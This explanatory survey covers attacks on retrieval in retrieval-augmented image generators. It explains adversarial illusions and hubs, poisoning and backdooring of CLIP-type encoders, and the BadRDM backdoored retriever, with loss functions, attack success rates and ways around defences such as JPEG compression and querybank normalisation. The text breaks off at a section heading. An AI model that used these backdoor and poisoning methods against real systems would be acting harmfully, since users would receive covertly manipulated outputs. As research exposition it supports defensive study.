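# Attacks on image–text retrieval that bias retrieval-augmented image generation

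## How image generators retrieve and use pictures

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Many are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each of many steps until an image remains. A diffusion model ordinarily relies on what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) also lets it use an external store. The system searches the store for items relevant to the prompt, and the model then works from both the prompt and those items. RAG was first used with language models, which drew on stores of text passages. In image-based RAG, the store holds pictures.

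*ImageAuditor* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system as a triple $S=(R,D,G)$: a retriever $R$, an image database $D$ and a generator $G$. If the generator is a diffusion model, the system is a retrieval-augmented diffusion model and outputs a new picture. If the generator is a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input), the system outputs a text answer. A developer can download the retriever and the pictures from different places, and can replace the pictures without retraining the generator.

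Designers accept the added complexity of retrieval largely because it helps with rare subjects. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Imagen*, noticed that picture quality depended heavily on how common the subject was. When prompted for a Chortai (a dog breed) or picarones (a food), the leading models of the time drew something invented or a more common relative. With retrieval, their model produced faithful and realistic pictures for about 80% of the prompts in a test of such subjects. This was at least 30% better than the best existing models, and most of the gain came from the rare ones.

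The other reason to retrieve pictures is to keep the model small. In *Semi-Parametric Neural Image Synthesis*, Blattmann, Rombach and colleagues (2022) argued that storing pictures is more efficient than compressing them into more and more weights. Their 400-million-parameter model beat ADM, a 554-million-parameter diffusion model without retrieval, on FID, the standard measure of how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones (lower is better). It also needed no captions for training.

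### One prompt, step by step

Before any prompt arrives, the operator runs every stored picture through an image encoder, a network that converts a picture into an embedding. An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, 512 of them in the system of Blattmann and colleagues. At that length, embeddings for a million pictures take up about 2 GB, and embeddings for 20 million take up about 41 GB.

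When the prompt comes in, a text encoder converts it into an embedding $e_q$ of the same length. The retriever then scores each stored picture $v_i$, with embedding $e_i$, by cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(e_q,e_i)=\frac{e_q\cdot e_i}{\|e_q\|\,\|e_i\|}$$

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The retriever keeps the $k$ pictures with the highest scores. Rombach, Blattmann and Ommer (2022) set $k$ to 19 in *Text-Guided Synthesis of Artistic Images with Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models*, while Zhang and colleagues give one to three as typical of the systems they study. Comparing the prompt with every picture would be slow, so large systems use approximate search. Blattmann and colleagues needed about 0.95 milliseconds to find 20 neighbours among 20 million pictures. However, a coarse index can miss true neighbours, as Abootorabi, Zobeiri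 and colleagues (2025) note in *Ask in Any Modality*, a survey of RAG across media.

Last comes generation. Fang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Retrievals Can Be Detrimental*, write one denoising step as

$$p_\theta\big(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,\;q,\;\xi_k(\phi(q),D)\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $q$ the prompt, $\phi$ the retriever's encoder and $\xi_k(\phi(q),D)$ the set of $k$ retrieved pictures. The retrieved set sits in the same position as the prompt. It is a condition on every step.

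This rule selects the top $k$ pictures even if the best of them is a poor match. Abootorabi and colleagues instead define retrieval with a minimum score that an item must reach, and *ImageRAG* (Shalev-Arkushin, Gal and colleagues, 2025) mentions such a threshold as an option. Without one, a planted picture only has to outscore the $k$-th best stored picture, and that score is lowest where the database holds nothing suitable. Rare subjects are therefore vulnerable, because a planted picture has few good matches to outscore and the generator relies most on its references there.

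Some pipelines add a second, slower model that re-sorts the candidates. Shalev-Arkushin and colleagues tried several and found no significant difference in most of their experiments, so they went back to plain cosine similarity. In their design, as in the earlier ones that search by embedding, one similarity score from one encoder determines which images the generator receives.

### How words and pictures come to share a space

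Comparing a sentence with a photograph only makes sense if both encoders place related things near each other. The usual encoder pair is CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced after training on 400 million image–text pairs. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs and scales all embeddings to length 1. In the notation of *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), with $z_i^t$ for the $i$-th caption and $z_i^v$ for its picture, the text-to-image loss is

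$$\mathcal{L}_i^{T\to I}=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i^t,z_i^v)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i^t,z_j^v)/\tau\big)}$$

The fraction is the probability of picking the right picture for caption $i$ out of the batch. The image-to-text loss $\mathcal{L}_i^{I\to T}$ does the same with the roles exchanged, and training minimises the average of both:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CLIP}}=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\mathcal{L}_i^{I\to T}+\mathcal{L}_i^{T\to I}\big)$$

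Minimising the contrastive loss raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers that of mismatched pairs in the batch, which produces cross-modal alignment. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly a small difference in similarity affects the odds. With $\tau=0.01$, a picture whose cosine similarity is 0.05 higher than another's is favoured over it by odds of $e^{5}$, or about 148 to 1.

If every similarity in the batch fell by the same amount, the numerator and denominator of the loss would shrink by the same factor, leaving the loss unchanged. Training therefore determines which pairs are closer than others, but does little to determine how close a true pair is in absolute terms. In practice, true pairs are not very close. In tests by Shalev-Arkushin and colleagues, the generator SDXL scored 0.94 on prompts for bird species, as rated automatically by a GPT model. This was close to the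 best result, yet the average CLIP similarity between prompt and picture was only 0.315.

These low numbers result from the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that CLIP's picture embeddings and text embeddings occupy clearly separate regions of the shared space, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes the gap as often pronounced in encoders of this type. Researchers disagree about its cause. Liang and colleagues attribute it to the random starting weights, which confine each encoder's output to its own narrow cone, and to contrastive training, which then preserves the separation. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports a simulation in which the gap remained at the end of training even without the starting-weight effect and other suspected causes, which suggests that the contrastive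 loss itself is responsible. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including too little training and training data in which one side of a pair carries information that the other lacks. It also notes that narrowing the gap after training can make the encoder perform worse, so operators have little incentive to try.

The gap between picture and caption embeddings does less harm to ordinary search than one might expect. Shifting every picture embedding by the same vector changes each picture's dot product with a given prompt by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same, leaving aside the rescaling to length 1. But the gap could help an attacker. If genuine matches score no higher than about 0.3, a picture altered so that its embedding moves out of the picture region and towards the captions could outrank them all. The gap also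 makes it harder to write a text query that retrieves one particular picture from a database. Zhang and colleagues found that even a strong caption of the picture did not do so reliably.

### How retrieved pictures enter the generator

Blattmann and colleagues, whose paper also appeared under the title *Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models*, feed the generator embeddings and no pixels. For each training picture $x$ they look up its $k$ nearest neighbours in the database (four in their main model) by CLIP similarity between pictures, and train the network to remove noise with those neighbours as a hint:

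$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\,t,\,\{\phi_{\mathrm{CLIP}}(y)\mid y\in\xi_k(x,D)\}\big)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

Here $z_t$ is a compressed, noisy version of $x$, and $\epsilon$ is the noise that the network $\epsilon_\theta$ has to predict. Only the weights $\theta$ change during training. The neighbours' embeddings enter the network through cross-attention, which gives each region of the unfinished picture its own weighted mix of all the conditioning vectors. The generator receives only the embeddings, which matters for security. A stored photograph that looks like a frying pan to a person will push the output towards cats if its embedding lies among those of cat pictures.

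At generation time the system has a text prompt but no picture to search with, so there are several options for what to feed the generator. Blattmann and colleagues compared the prompt's CLIP embedding alone, that embedding plus $k-1$ retrieved pictures, and $k$ retrieved pictures alone. On unusual and fictional prompts, the text embedding alone worked best and the retrieved pictures alone worked worst. Using only retrieved pictures also leaves a system most exposed to a biased retriever, because the retriever's output then completely determines the content.

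Rombach and colleagues also replaced the database of photographs with 138,000 paintings after training. Without retraining, the same model produced artwork-like pictures of whatever the prompt named. In a footnote, they call the database "essentially a part of the model weights", which creates a security problem because anyone who can edit the pictures can in effect edit the model. They then compared swapping the database with the ordinary method of adding "in the style of" to the prompt, generating 70 pictures per style with each method. A style classifier recognised the intended style more often with the swapped database in almost every case. The classifier itself relied on CLIP features and was right only 77% of the time, so the size of the advantage is somewhat uncertain.

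Sheynin, Ashual and colleagues (2022), in *KNN-Diffusion*, arrived at nearly the same design, always using the prompt's embedding together with the neighbours' embeddings. They used retrieval partly to address the modality gap. Their generator trains on picture embeddings but receives a text embedding in use, and the retrieved pictures give it the kind of input it trained on. On MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, FID was much better with retrieval, at 12.5 compared with 32.8 for a version trained and run without it.

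One experiment resembles, in hindsight, a harmless version of an attack. It sorted the retrieved neighbours for each prompt into five groups by an automatic aesthetic score and gave the generator one group at a time. Groups with higher scores led to more attractive images on average. The prompt and the weights stayed the same, so the choice of references alone caused the difference.

Unlike both, Re-Imagen retrieves pairs of pictures and captions, and passes the actual pixels through the same encoder stack that processes the unfinished picture. Attention then extracts the relevant parts. Its retriever can use CLIP, but the main results use BM25, a formula that ranks captions by the words they share with the prompt. An attacker can fool such a retriever with a misleading caption, without manipulating the embedding space.

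Chen and colleagues also had to stop either the prompt or the neighbours from taking over the picture. Their solution uses two noise predictions, where $c_p$ is the prompt and $c_n$ the retrieved neighbours:

$$\hat\epsilon_p=w_p\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_p,c_n,t)-(w_p-1)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_n,t)$$
$$\hat\epsilon_n=w_n\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_p,c_n,t)-(w_n-1)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_p,t)$$

With a weight above 1, $\hat\epsilon_p$ exaggerates whatever the prompt adds and $\hat\epsilon_n$ exaggerates whatever the neighbours add. At each step the sampler uses $\hat\epsilon_p$ with probability $\eta$ and $\hat\epsilon_n$ otherwise. A lower $\eta$ therefore makes the output follow the retrieved material more closely. This helps with rare subjects and would presumably help a poisoner too, though no experiment in the paper tests that. On MS-COCO the model's FID was 5.25 with a database from the same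 domain and 6.88 with one from outside it. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain on this dataset to the references "biasing the model" towards their own style.

All these systems train a generator to use retrieved pictures. ImageRAG instead works with ordinary generators that already accept reference pictures, either natively (OmniGen) or through an adapter, a small add-on that lets a text-to-image model take image prompts (IP-Adapter for SDXL, OminiControl for FLUX). The generator first produces an image from the prompt without references. A vision-language model compares this image with the prompt and, if any concepts are missing, lists them and writes a detailed caption for each. CLIP then searches 350,000 web pictures for the best match to each caption, and the generator produces the image again using those matches as references. On the plant and animal species of the iNaturalist dataset,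 the GPT rating rose from 0.07 to 0.56 for OmniGen, from 0.07 to 0.31 for FLUX and from 0.51 to 0.70 for SDXL.

In such a system, the retriever receives only a caption written by another model, not the user's own words, and no retrieval takes place if the first draft is good enough. An attack tuned to exact prompts may therefore be less effective, although attackers could instead target common wording in the generated captions.

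*RealRAG* (2025), by contrast, trains the retrieval side, and Shalev-Arkushin and colleagues say this training must be repeated for each base generator. Newer designs use retrieved images more directly. *AR-RAG* (2025) retrieves image patches during generation, and *PixARG* (2026) uses real images as pixel-level starting material for diffusion. Neither paper is about security, but the more directly a generator reuses retrieved pixels, the less a planted picture's effect depends on its content surviving an encoder.

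### Where an attacker can act

An attacker can bias the ranking through the picture database, the retriever or the query. Adding or altering pictures in the database is the simplest form of poisoning. According to Zhang and colleagues, these databases typically come from web crawls with poorly documented origins, so an attacker may be able to add a picture without breaking in. An attacker may also tamper with the retriever. Fang and colleagues consider a supplier who retrains a retriever's text encoder, then offers the retriever and a matching database for free download. The retraining can install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, here a short string. Prompts without the trigger work normally, so someone testing the retriever would miss the backdoor. Finally, someone who can write or extend the text of a request can search for wording whose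 embedding lies close to that of a chosen stored picture.

An attacker has white-box access to a component if they can see its weights, and so compute its gradients, and black-box access if they can only submit inputs and observe outputs. One attack often combines white-box access to some components with black-box access to others. Fang and colleagues assume full control of the retriever and no knowledge of the victim's generator. Zhang and colleagues assume by default that the attacker can compute the retriever's embeddings but can reach the rest of the system only through its public interface. They justify this by arguing that deployed systems overwhelmingly use off-the-shelf CLIP variants, and that some providers sell access to the embeddings. The argument is a good one, and it means that often little besides the generator is black-box in a "black-box system". If the encoder is unknown,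 the attacker can optimise against a substitute, called a shadow model, and hope that the attack also works on the real encoder.

Published results come as two rates. The retrieval success rate is the share of attacked queries for which the attacker's chosen item is among the retrieved pictures. The generation success rate is the share whose final output shows the attacker's chosen content. Papers vary in the details (one planted picture among the top $k$ may count as success, or all $k$ may have to be planted), so figures from different papers are seldom comparable to the decimal. Zhang and colleagues split the scores in their own attack according to whether retrieval succeeded, and the same split works for the two rates. Write $\rho$ for the retrieval success rate, $g_{\text{hit}}$ for the chance of the chosen content appearing when the planted item is retrieved, and $g_{\text{miss}}$ for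 the chance when it is not:

$$P(\text{generation success})=\rho\,g_{\text{hit}}+(1-\rho)\,g_{\text{miss}}$$

With invented values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.02, the result is about 0.63. A paper that reports only $\rho=0.9$ shows that the picture is retrieved, but not how much the generator uses it. The last term also matters, because if a generator draws the chosen content in 20% of cases without any attack, a success rate of 25% means the attack had little effect.

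An attack can bias the output in three ways. It can replace the subject, as in the work of Fang and colleagues, where a user asks for a frying egg with the trigger in the prompt and gets a cat on a bed. The user will notice at once, but only after the picture has been generated. An attack can also favour one stored item, so that a particular photograph or product keeps turning up as a reference for requests that would not normally retrieve it. Zhang and colleagues force the retrieval of a single picture for a benign purpose, to let copyright holders find out whether a database contains their work, but an advertiser would face the same retrieval problem. Finally, an attack can skew results across many requests, for instance so that requests for "a doctor" bring back mostly men. Each picture still matches its prompt, so inspecting outputs one at a time won't reveal the skew. Measuring it takes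 a large sample and a stated baseline for what the proportions would have been without the attack.

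## Attacks on shared image–text embeddings before 2025

Later attacks on retrieval-augmented image generators build on earlier attacks against image–text encoders. Some of the earlier attacks alter a stored image without changing the encoder, while others tamper with the encoder's training data.

### How one altered picture can outrank the true matches

True image–text pairs in CLIP-type encoders have a similarity of only about 0.3, so an altered picture can outrank them with a moderate score. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels also contains about 150,000 colour values, and an attacker can move the embedding far by making tiny changes to many of them.

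Let $f$ be the image encoder, $g$ the text encoder, $x$ the picture the attacker wants to promote and $q_1,\dots,q_n$ a set of text queries. The attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,g(q_i)\big)$$

The constraint limits the change to each colour value. At the common setting $\epsilon=16/255$, no value changes by more than 16 on the 0–255 scale. An attacker with white-box access to the encoder can use projected gradient descent, which computes the gradient, takes a small step, clips the result back inside the limit, and repeats this process a thousand times or more.

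In an example with invented numbers, a database holds a good photograph for each of three queries, "a red bicycle", "a bowl of soup" and "a lighthouse at dusk", which score 0.31, 0.29 and 0.32. The attacker's picture, an advertisement for trainers, starts at about 0.02 on all three queries. After the optimisation it scores 0.52, 0.47 and 0.51, a mean of 0.50, and ranks first for all three. The mean alone does not guarantee this, because scores of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20 have the same mean but would leave the picture below the lighthouse photograph on the third query.

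How close can one picture get to many queries at once? The mean in the objective can be rewritten as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(f(x+\delta),g(q_i)\big)=\|c\|\,\cos\big(f(x+\delta),c\big),\qquad c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{g(q_i)}{\|g(q_i)\|}$$

so the best possible embedding points straight at the centre $c$ of the queries, and its mean similarity to them is $\|c\|$. If the queries pointed in unrelated directions, $\|c\|$ would shrink towards zero as $n$ grew, and no single picture could match them all. But captions crowd together in one region. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, measured this in ImageBind, an open encoder that extends CLIP to sound and other media. Random captions had an average similarity of 0.219 to each other, which implies a ceiling of about $\sqrt{0.219}\approx0.47$. The measured similarity between the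 centre and the captions was 0.454, while captions and their true pictures averaged only 0.311. A picture near the centre can therefore be closer to a typical caption than that caption's own photograph is.

### Illusions: one picture, one caption

With $n=1$, the optimisation matches a picture to a single text. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, which has the same first author, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) called the result an adversarial illusion, a picture that looks unchanged to a person but whose embedding matches a text the attacker chose. They paired each of 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with a random wrong label and optimised for 7,500 steps.

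In ImageBind, photographs and their correct labels had an average similarity of 0.29. Changing each colour value by at most one step out of 255 raised the similarity to a wrong label chosen by the attacker to 0.57. With changes of up to 16 steps, it reached 0.96, and the encoder placed every altered photograph closest to the attacker's label. If an attacker planted such a picture for a known prompt, it would score far higher than the genuine matches.

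These figures assume white-box access. Without it, the attack's success depended on how closely the substitute encoder resembled the target. Illusions made on one encoder worked on 88% to 100% of the test pictures when the target shared its architecture, and on at most 1% when it did not. Optimising against two versions of OpenCLIP (an open reimplementation of CLIP) at once improved transfer, with success rates of 100% on ImageBind and 90% on a partially trained version of AudioCLIP, an encoder for images, text and sound. The illusions did not transfer to the finished version of AudioCLIP.

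The attack also fooled Titan, a commercial encoder from Amazon whose internals are secret, on 42% of the test pictures. Zhang and colleagues started from illusions made on open encoders and refined them by random search, using only Titan's embeddings as feedback. The attack cost about $108 per 100 pictures.

They then tried two defences. Compressing each picture as a JPEG before encoding it removed much of the fine detail that the attack relied on, and cut the success rate on ImageBind from 100% to 5%. But when the attacker included an approximation of JPEG compression in the optimisation, the success rate against the protected encoder rose to 88%. The other defence tries to detect illusions by comparing a picture's embedding with those of slightly blurred, shifted or recoloured copies. Ordinary pictures had an average similarity of 0.88 to their copies, compared with 0.37 for illusions.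 But the JPEG-resistant illusions scored 0.78, and their range overlapped with that of ordinary pictures.

A more recent defence runs the incoming picture through a generative model, such as a variational autoencoder, which compresses the picture and then reconstructs it. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) combined several reconstructions, which brought the success rate of illusions on ImageBind close to zero. The experience with JPEG is a reason for caution, and the defence should be judged by how often attacks succeed when the attacker knows about the reconstruction step and optimises through it.

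### Hubs: one picture, thousands of captions

An illusion needs a known target text, but users phrase requests in many different ways. A hub avoids this problem because it is close to very many unrelated queries. Some hubs occur naturally, because in high-dimensional spaces a few points are near an unusual number of others. Zhang and colleagues made hubs deliberately, by moving a picture's embedding towards the centre $c$ of a sample of queries.

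Their main test used MS COCO, with 5,000 pictures as the database and 25,000 captions as queries. The attacker had white-box access to the encoder and saw 100 random captions, but none of the other pictures. In each trial, the attacker altered an ordinary picture within the 16-step limit and put it back in the database. With ImageBind, one altered picture ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions, whereas the strongest natural hub ranked first for 102. Over 100 trials, the altered picture ranked first for an average of 85.1% of captions. The altered pictures had an average similarity of 0.392 to the captions, compared with 0.311 for true pairs. More sample captions barely helped, and the first-place rate was still 62.8% when the limit was halved to 8 steps.

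The damage depends on how many pictures the generator uses. The share of captions whose correct picture ranked first fell from 48.4% to 10.9%, but the share with the correct picture in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because one hub takes up only one place in the ranking. A generator that uses one reference picture would therefore receive only the hub for most prompts, while one that uses 19 would receive the hub and 18 other pictures. However, an attacker could plant several hubs.

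Image-to-image search was much harder to attack than text-to-image search, the kind that most image generators need. In ImageBind, hubs came first for only 5.5% of picture queries, although they reached the top ten for 87.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because of the modality gap, the tendency of embeddings to cluster by medium. Genuine matches score higher when the query is also a picture, so a hub that scores high enough to beat them on a text query may not beat them on a picture query.

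A picture that turns up for everything is also easy to notice, so the attacker can instead compute the centre from queries about only one concept. In one version, the concept was a single word, such as "cars". In another, it was one of 1,000 clusters of captions that an algorithm had grouped by meaning. The table below gives the share of captions for which the hub ranked first in ImageBind, with and without a defence called querybank normalisation.

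| Type of hub | Targeted captions, no defence | Targeted captions, with defence | Unrelated captions, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 85.1% | 0.0% | not applicable |
| One word | 28.6% | 22.9% | 0.2% |
| One cluster | 100.0% | 95.3% | 8.6% |

Querybank normalisation was designed for natural hubs. The operator keeps a bank of typical queries and records, for each stored picture $j$, its similarities $p_{j1},\dots,p_{jK}$ to the $K$ closest queries in the bank. If the top result for a new query also ranks highly for queries in the bank, the system replaces its score $s_j$ with

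$$\frac{\exp(\beta s_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(\beta p_{jk})}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. A universal hub is close to many queries in the bank, so the denominator is large and the hub drops down the ranking. A hub for one topic is close to few of them and largely escapes. It is also the more useful kind for someone who wants to promote a product or distort one subject.

The defence also can't catch a new hub at once unless the operator redoes the calculation whenever someone adds a picture, which Zhang and colleagues consider impractical for large systems that change constantly. With a much faster version of the defence, universal hubs came first for 3.3% of captions but reached the top ten for 45.2%, which would matter to a generator that uses many references. Ordinary image processing, such as compression and blurring, did worse. It lowered the retriever's normal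 first-place accuracy by 14.1% on average, and hubs optimised to withstand the same processing still came first for 24.6% of captions.

An attacker who doesn't know the real queries has to build hubs from other text. Hubs built from captions of a video collection, MSR-VTT, ranked first for 35.8% of MS COCO captions, and hubs built from descriptions of bird species ranked first for only 4.8%. Cluster hubs built from the video captions did better, ranking first for 91.1%. The 91.1% is more convincing than the 100% in the table because the attacker did not build these hubs from MS COCO captions.

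Knowledge of the encoder mattered more. Universal hubs made on other encoders ranked first for about 77% of captions when one of those encoders was closely related to the target, and for at most 0.2% when none was. A search that queried the target encoder 100,000 times produced hubs that ranked first for between 0.7% and 5.0% of captions. Black-box attacks on an unfamiliar encoder were therefore weak at the time, but many systems use a variant of CLIP, so an attacker can often guess a related encoder.

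### Attacks through text, and a head start for generated pictures

The same weakness exists when the query is a picture and the database holds text. The attacker can't make small pixel changes to text, and has to choose words or word fragments, called tokens. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method that needs only the encoder's embeddings. The method draws thousands of random token strings, puts each in front of the attacker's text and measures the combined text's similarity to the query. It then makes the tokens from the best fifth of the strings more likely in the next draw, and repeats this for 30 rounds.

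Chang and colleagues mostly tested text searches, but they also tested OpenCLIP on MS COCO, using images to search for text. Inserting a few tokens gave near-perfect recall, meaning that the planted text almost always appeared among the results. In the text-only experiments, success depended on how well the genuine documents matched the query. On MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the query of 0.75 where the attack succeeded, and a higher one, up to 0.82, where it failed. Captions score only around 0.3 against their matching images, so planted text can outrank them with a much lower similarity than it needs in text searches, which probably explains why a few tokens were enough.

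An attacker may gain an advantage just by using AI-generated pictures, without optimising them. Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Relevance Bias*, found that text–image retrievers tend to rank AI-generated pictures above real ones, even when the generated pictures match the query no better. The preference appeared in retrievers with different architectures and training data, and it grew when the training data included generated pictures. They traced the preference to extra information that the image encoder adds to the embeddings of generated pictures. This information is similar across subjects and raises the relevance score.

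This bias can affect an image database collected from the web even if nobody intends it. It may also help an attacker who uploads generated pictures of the chosen content, since it would give them an advantage over photographs. The pictures would need no pixel changes of the kind that some defences look for, so those defences would miss them. However, the advantage is probably much smaller than that of an optimised hub.

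### Poisoning the encoder's training data

The attacks described so far leave the encoder unchanged. An attacker can also plant examples in the encoder's training data, because encoders like CLIP train on hundreds of millions of web pictures that nobody checks by hand. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) was the first paper to study this for encoders trained on image–text pairs. In its simplest attack, the attacker chooses one picture and a wrong label, such as "basketball", and adds several copies of the picture to the training data, each with a different caption about basketball.

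Training can bring a mismatched picture and caption together by moving either one's embedding, but the attack works only if the picture's embedding moves. Using many different captions is important because moving the one picture's embedding is then simpler than moving the embeddings of all the captions.

Three such pairs among 3 million made the encoder assign the chosen label to the picture 40% of the time, out of 1,000 possible labels. With 15 pairs among 15 million, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. The poisoned encoders otherwise showed no statistically significant loss of accuracy.

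Carlini and Terzis also installed a backdoor with a visible trigger, a checkerboard patch covering less than 1% of the picture. They put the patch on 300 different training pictures, 0.01% of the data, with captions for the target label. Afterwards, adding the patch to a new picture produced the target label about half the time. Any two pictures with the patch had a similarity of about 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for random pictures, so the encoder in effect treated the patch as the picture's main subject. Larger models were easier to backdoor, and the attack never worked on models with 1 million parameters but always worked on models with 30 million.

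These experiments measured classification, which chooses the best label for a single picture. Text-to-image retrieval instead ranks many pictures against one query, so a poisoned picture also has to outrank every genuine picture of a basketball. The success rates therefore don't measure retrieval success, although a patch that moves pictures' embeddings closer to those of a label's captions should help with both tasks. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) reviews the attacks and defences that followed, including work on graphs and on models that many devices train together.

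*BadCM* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, October 2024) tested a backdoor on retrieval itself. This is a different group from the one behind illusions and hubs. The attacker supplies part of the training data but does not control the training. To hide the trigger, BadCM finds the parts of a picture that matter most to its caption by masking one object at a time and measuring how much the CLIP similarity drops. A generator network then adds faint changes to those areas, chosen to affect the embedding in the same way as a visible patch. In captions, BadCM replaces keywords with similar words, turning "skateboard" into "snowboard" and "field" into "courtyard".

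The attacker poisoned 5% of the training data, giving those examples a false category label so that queries with the trigger would return items from that category. On MS COCO, the attack's targeted mean average precision was 64.96 when text queries searched images and 71.62 when image queries searched text, and retrieval for ordinary queries hardly changed. This metric measures how consistently items from the chosen category fill the top of the results, not the percentage of queries on which the attack worked. Zhang and colleagues don't report a clean model's score for comparison, and a common category would appear in many results even without an attack.

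The BadCM paper adapted five existing defences to retrieval. Four barely weakened the attack, including one that removes rarely used neurons, one that erases suspicious parts of a picture, and SPECTRE, which removes suspicious training examples. At a realistic poisoning rate of 5%, SPECTRE was nearly useless even against an old attack that uses a visible patch. The fifth defence, ONION, looks for out-of-place words in the query. It worked better, cutting the text-query score from 65.17 to 36.05.

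BadCM is less relevant to image generators than its subject suggests, because it attacked older retrievers that learn from category labels and works by changing those labels. CLIP is trained without such labels, so an attacker would have to poison its pairs of pictures and captions, as Carlini and Terzis did, or retrain the encoder, as in the later BadRDM attack on diffusion models.

### From a high rank to a generated image

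None of these studies measured what a generator produces when a retriever supplies it with an altered picture. The hub paper leaves retrieval-augmented generation to future work. The closest evidence comes from the illusion experiments, in which Zhang and colleagues gave a diffusion model the embedding of an altered photograph without a retrieval step. A classifier ranked the attacker's chosen subject first for 64% of the generated images and in its top five for 92%. The photograph's original subject almost never appeared.

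This implies that a hub could rank first and still fail as an advertisement if the generator receives only embeddings. The hub's embedding has moved towards the centre of thousands of captions and away from the trainers it shows, so the generator might draw something vague without trainers. A generator that receives the pixels through a different encoder might reproduce the trainers well.

An attack can also achieve a high rank with less similarity than it needs to produce a convincing generated image. When Zhang and colleagues attacked ImageBind using only its output embeddings, they stopped each search as soon as the encoder ranked the attacker's label first. The attack succeeded on 98% of pictures, with an average similarity of 0.26, but the attacker's subject was not the classifier's top prediction for any of the images generated from those embeddings. Continuing to 100,000 calls per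 picture raised the average similarity to 0.37 and the share of generated images that showed the subject to 38%.

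## A backdoored retriever for diffusion models

Hubs and illusions move a stored picture's embedding towards the queries. BadRDM instead retrains the prompt encoder so that any prompt containing a trigger is embedded close to pictures the attacker chose. Fang and colleagues, who first posted the work in January 2025 and published it at the ACL conference in July 2026, describe BadRDM as the first backdoor attack on retrieval-augmented diffusion models. They measured the generated images as well as the search results.

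The attacker is a supplier who publishes a database and a matching retriever on a platform such as Hugging Face but never touches the victim's generator. To retrain the encoder, the supplier needs captioned pictures similar to those in the database, which anyone can get from public datasets.

### Training the text encoder

The supplier starts with a small set $V$ of $m$ target pictures showing what the attacker wants the generator to draw. With $f$ for the image encoder and $g$ for the text encoder, their mean embedding is

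$$e_{\text{tar}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{v\in V}f(v)$$

Training takes batches of $N$ ordinary pictures $v_i$ with captions $t_i$, and puts the trigger in front of each caption to make a triggered caption $t_i'$. The poisoning loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{poi}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{S\big(e_{\text{tar}},g(t_i')\big)}{S\big(e_{\text{tar}},g(t_i')\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{N}S\big(f(v_j),g(t_i')\big)}$$

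where $S(a,b)=\exp(\mathrm{sim}(a,b)/\tau)$, as in CLIP's own training. The numerator measures how close the triggered caption is to the target pictures. The sum in the denominator measures how close it is to the other pictures in the batch, including the one that the caption originally described. The fraction is therefore the probability of picking the target over everything else, and the loss is small when that probability is near 1.

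Suppose that a triggered caption starts out equally similar to the target and to 96 other pictures. The fraction is 1/97 and the loss is about 4.6. If training raises the similarity to the target to 0.70 and leaves the others at 0.10, then at the paper's temperature of $\tau=0.1$ the fraction becomes 0.81 and the loss drops to 0.21. (These similarities are invented.)

The gradient shows what happens to the caption. If all embeddings have length 1 and $p_j$ is picture $j$'s share of the denominator, then one step of gradient descent moves the triggered caption's embedding in the direction

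$$\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_j\,\big(e_{\text{tar}}-f(v_j)\big)$$

Training pushes the caption away from each ordinary picture and towards the target, most strongly for the pictures that the caption still matches best. At the start, the best match is usually the caption's own picture, so training breaks the true association first.

Using this loss alone could damage the encoder for ordinary prompts. Fang and colleagues therefore add the retriever's original training loss on captions without the trigger. For CLIP this benign loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$, is the two-way contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}$ given earlier. The total is

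$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{poi}}$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0.1 and reduced to 0.05 halfway through. The exact value hardly matters, since the attack still worked well with $\lambda$ anywhere from 0.01 to 1.

Fang and colleagues fine-tune only the text encoder, partly because contrastive fine-tuning of such encoders sometimes collapses and has to be restarted. With the image encoder frozen, training collapsed only once or twice in all their experiments. They trained on 500,000 captioned web pictures from the CC3M dataset, making ten passes over the data on consumer RTX 3090 graphics cards.

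### Choosing the target pictures

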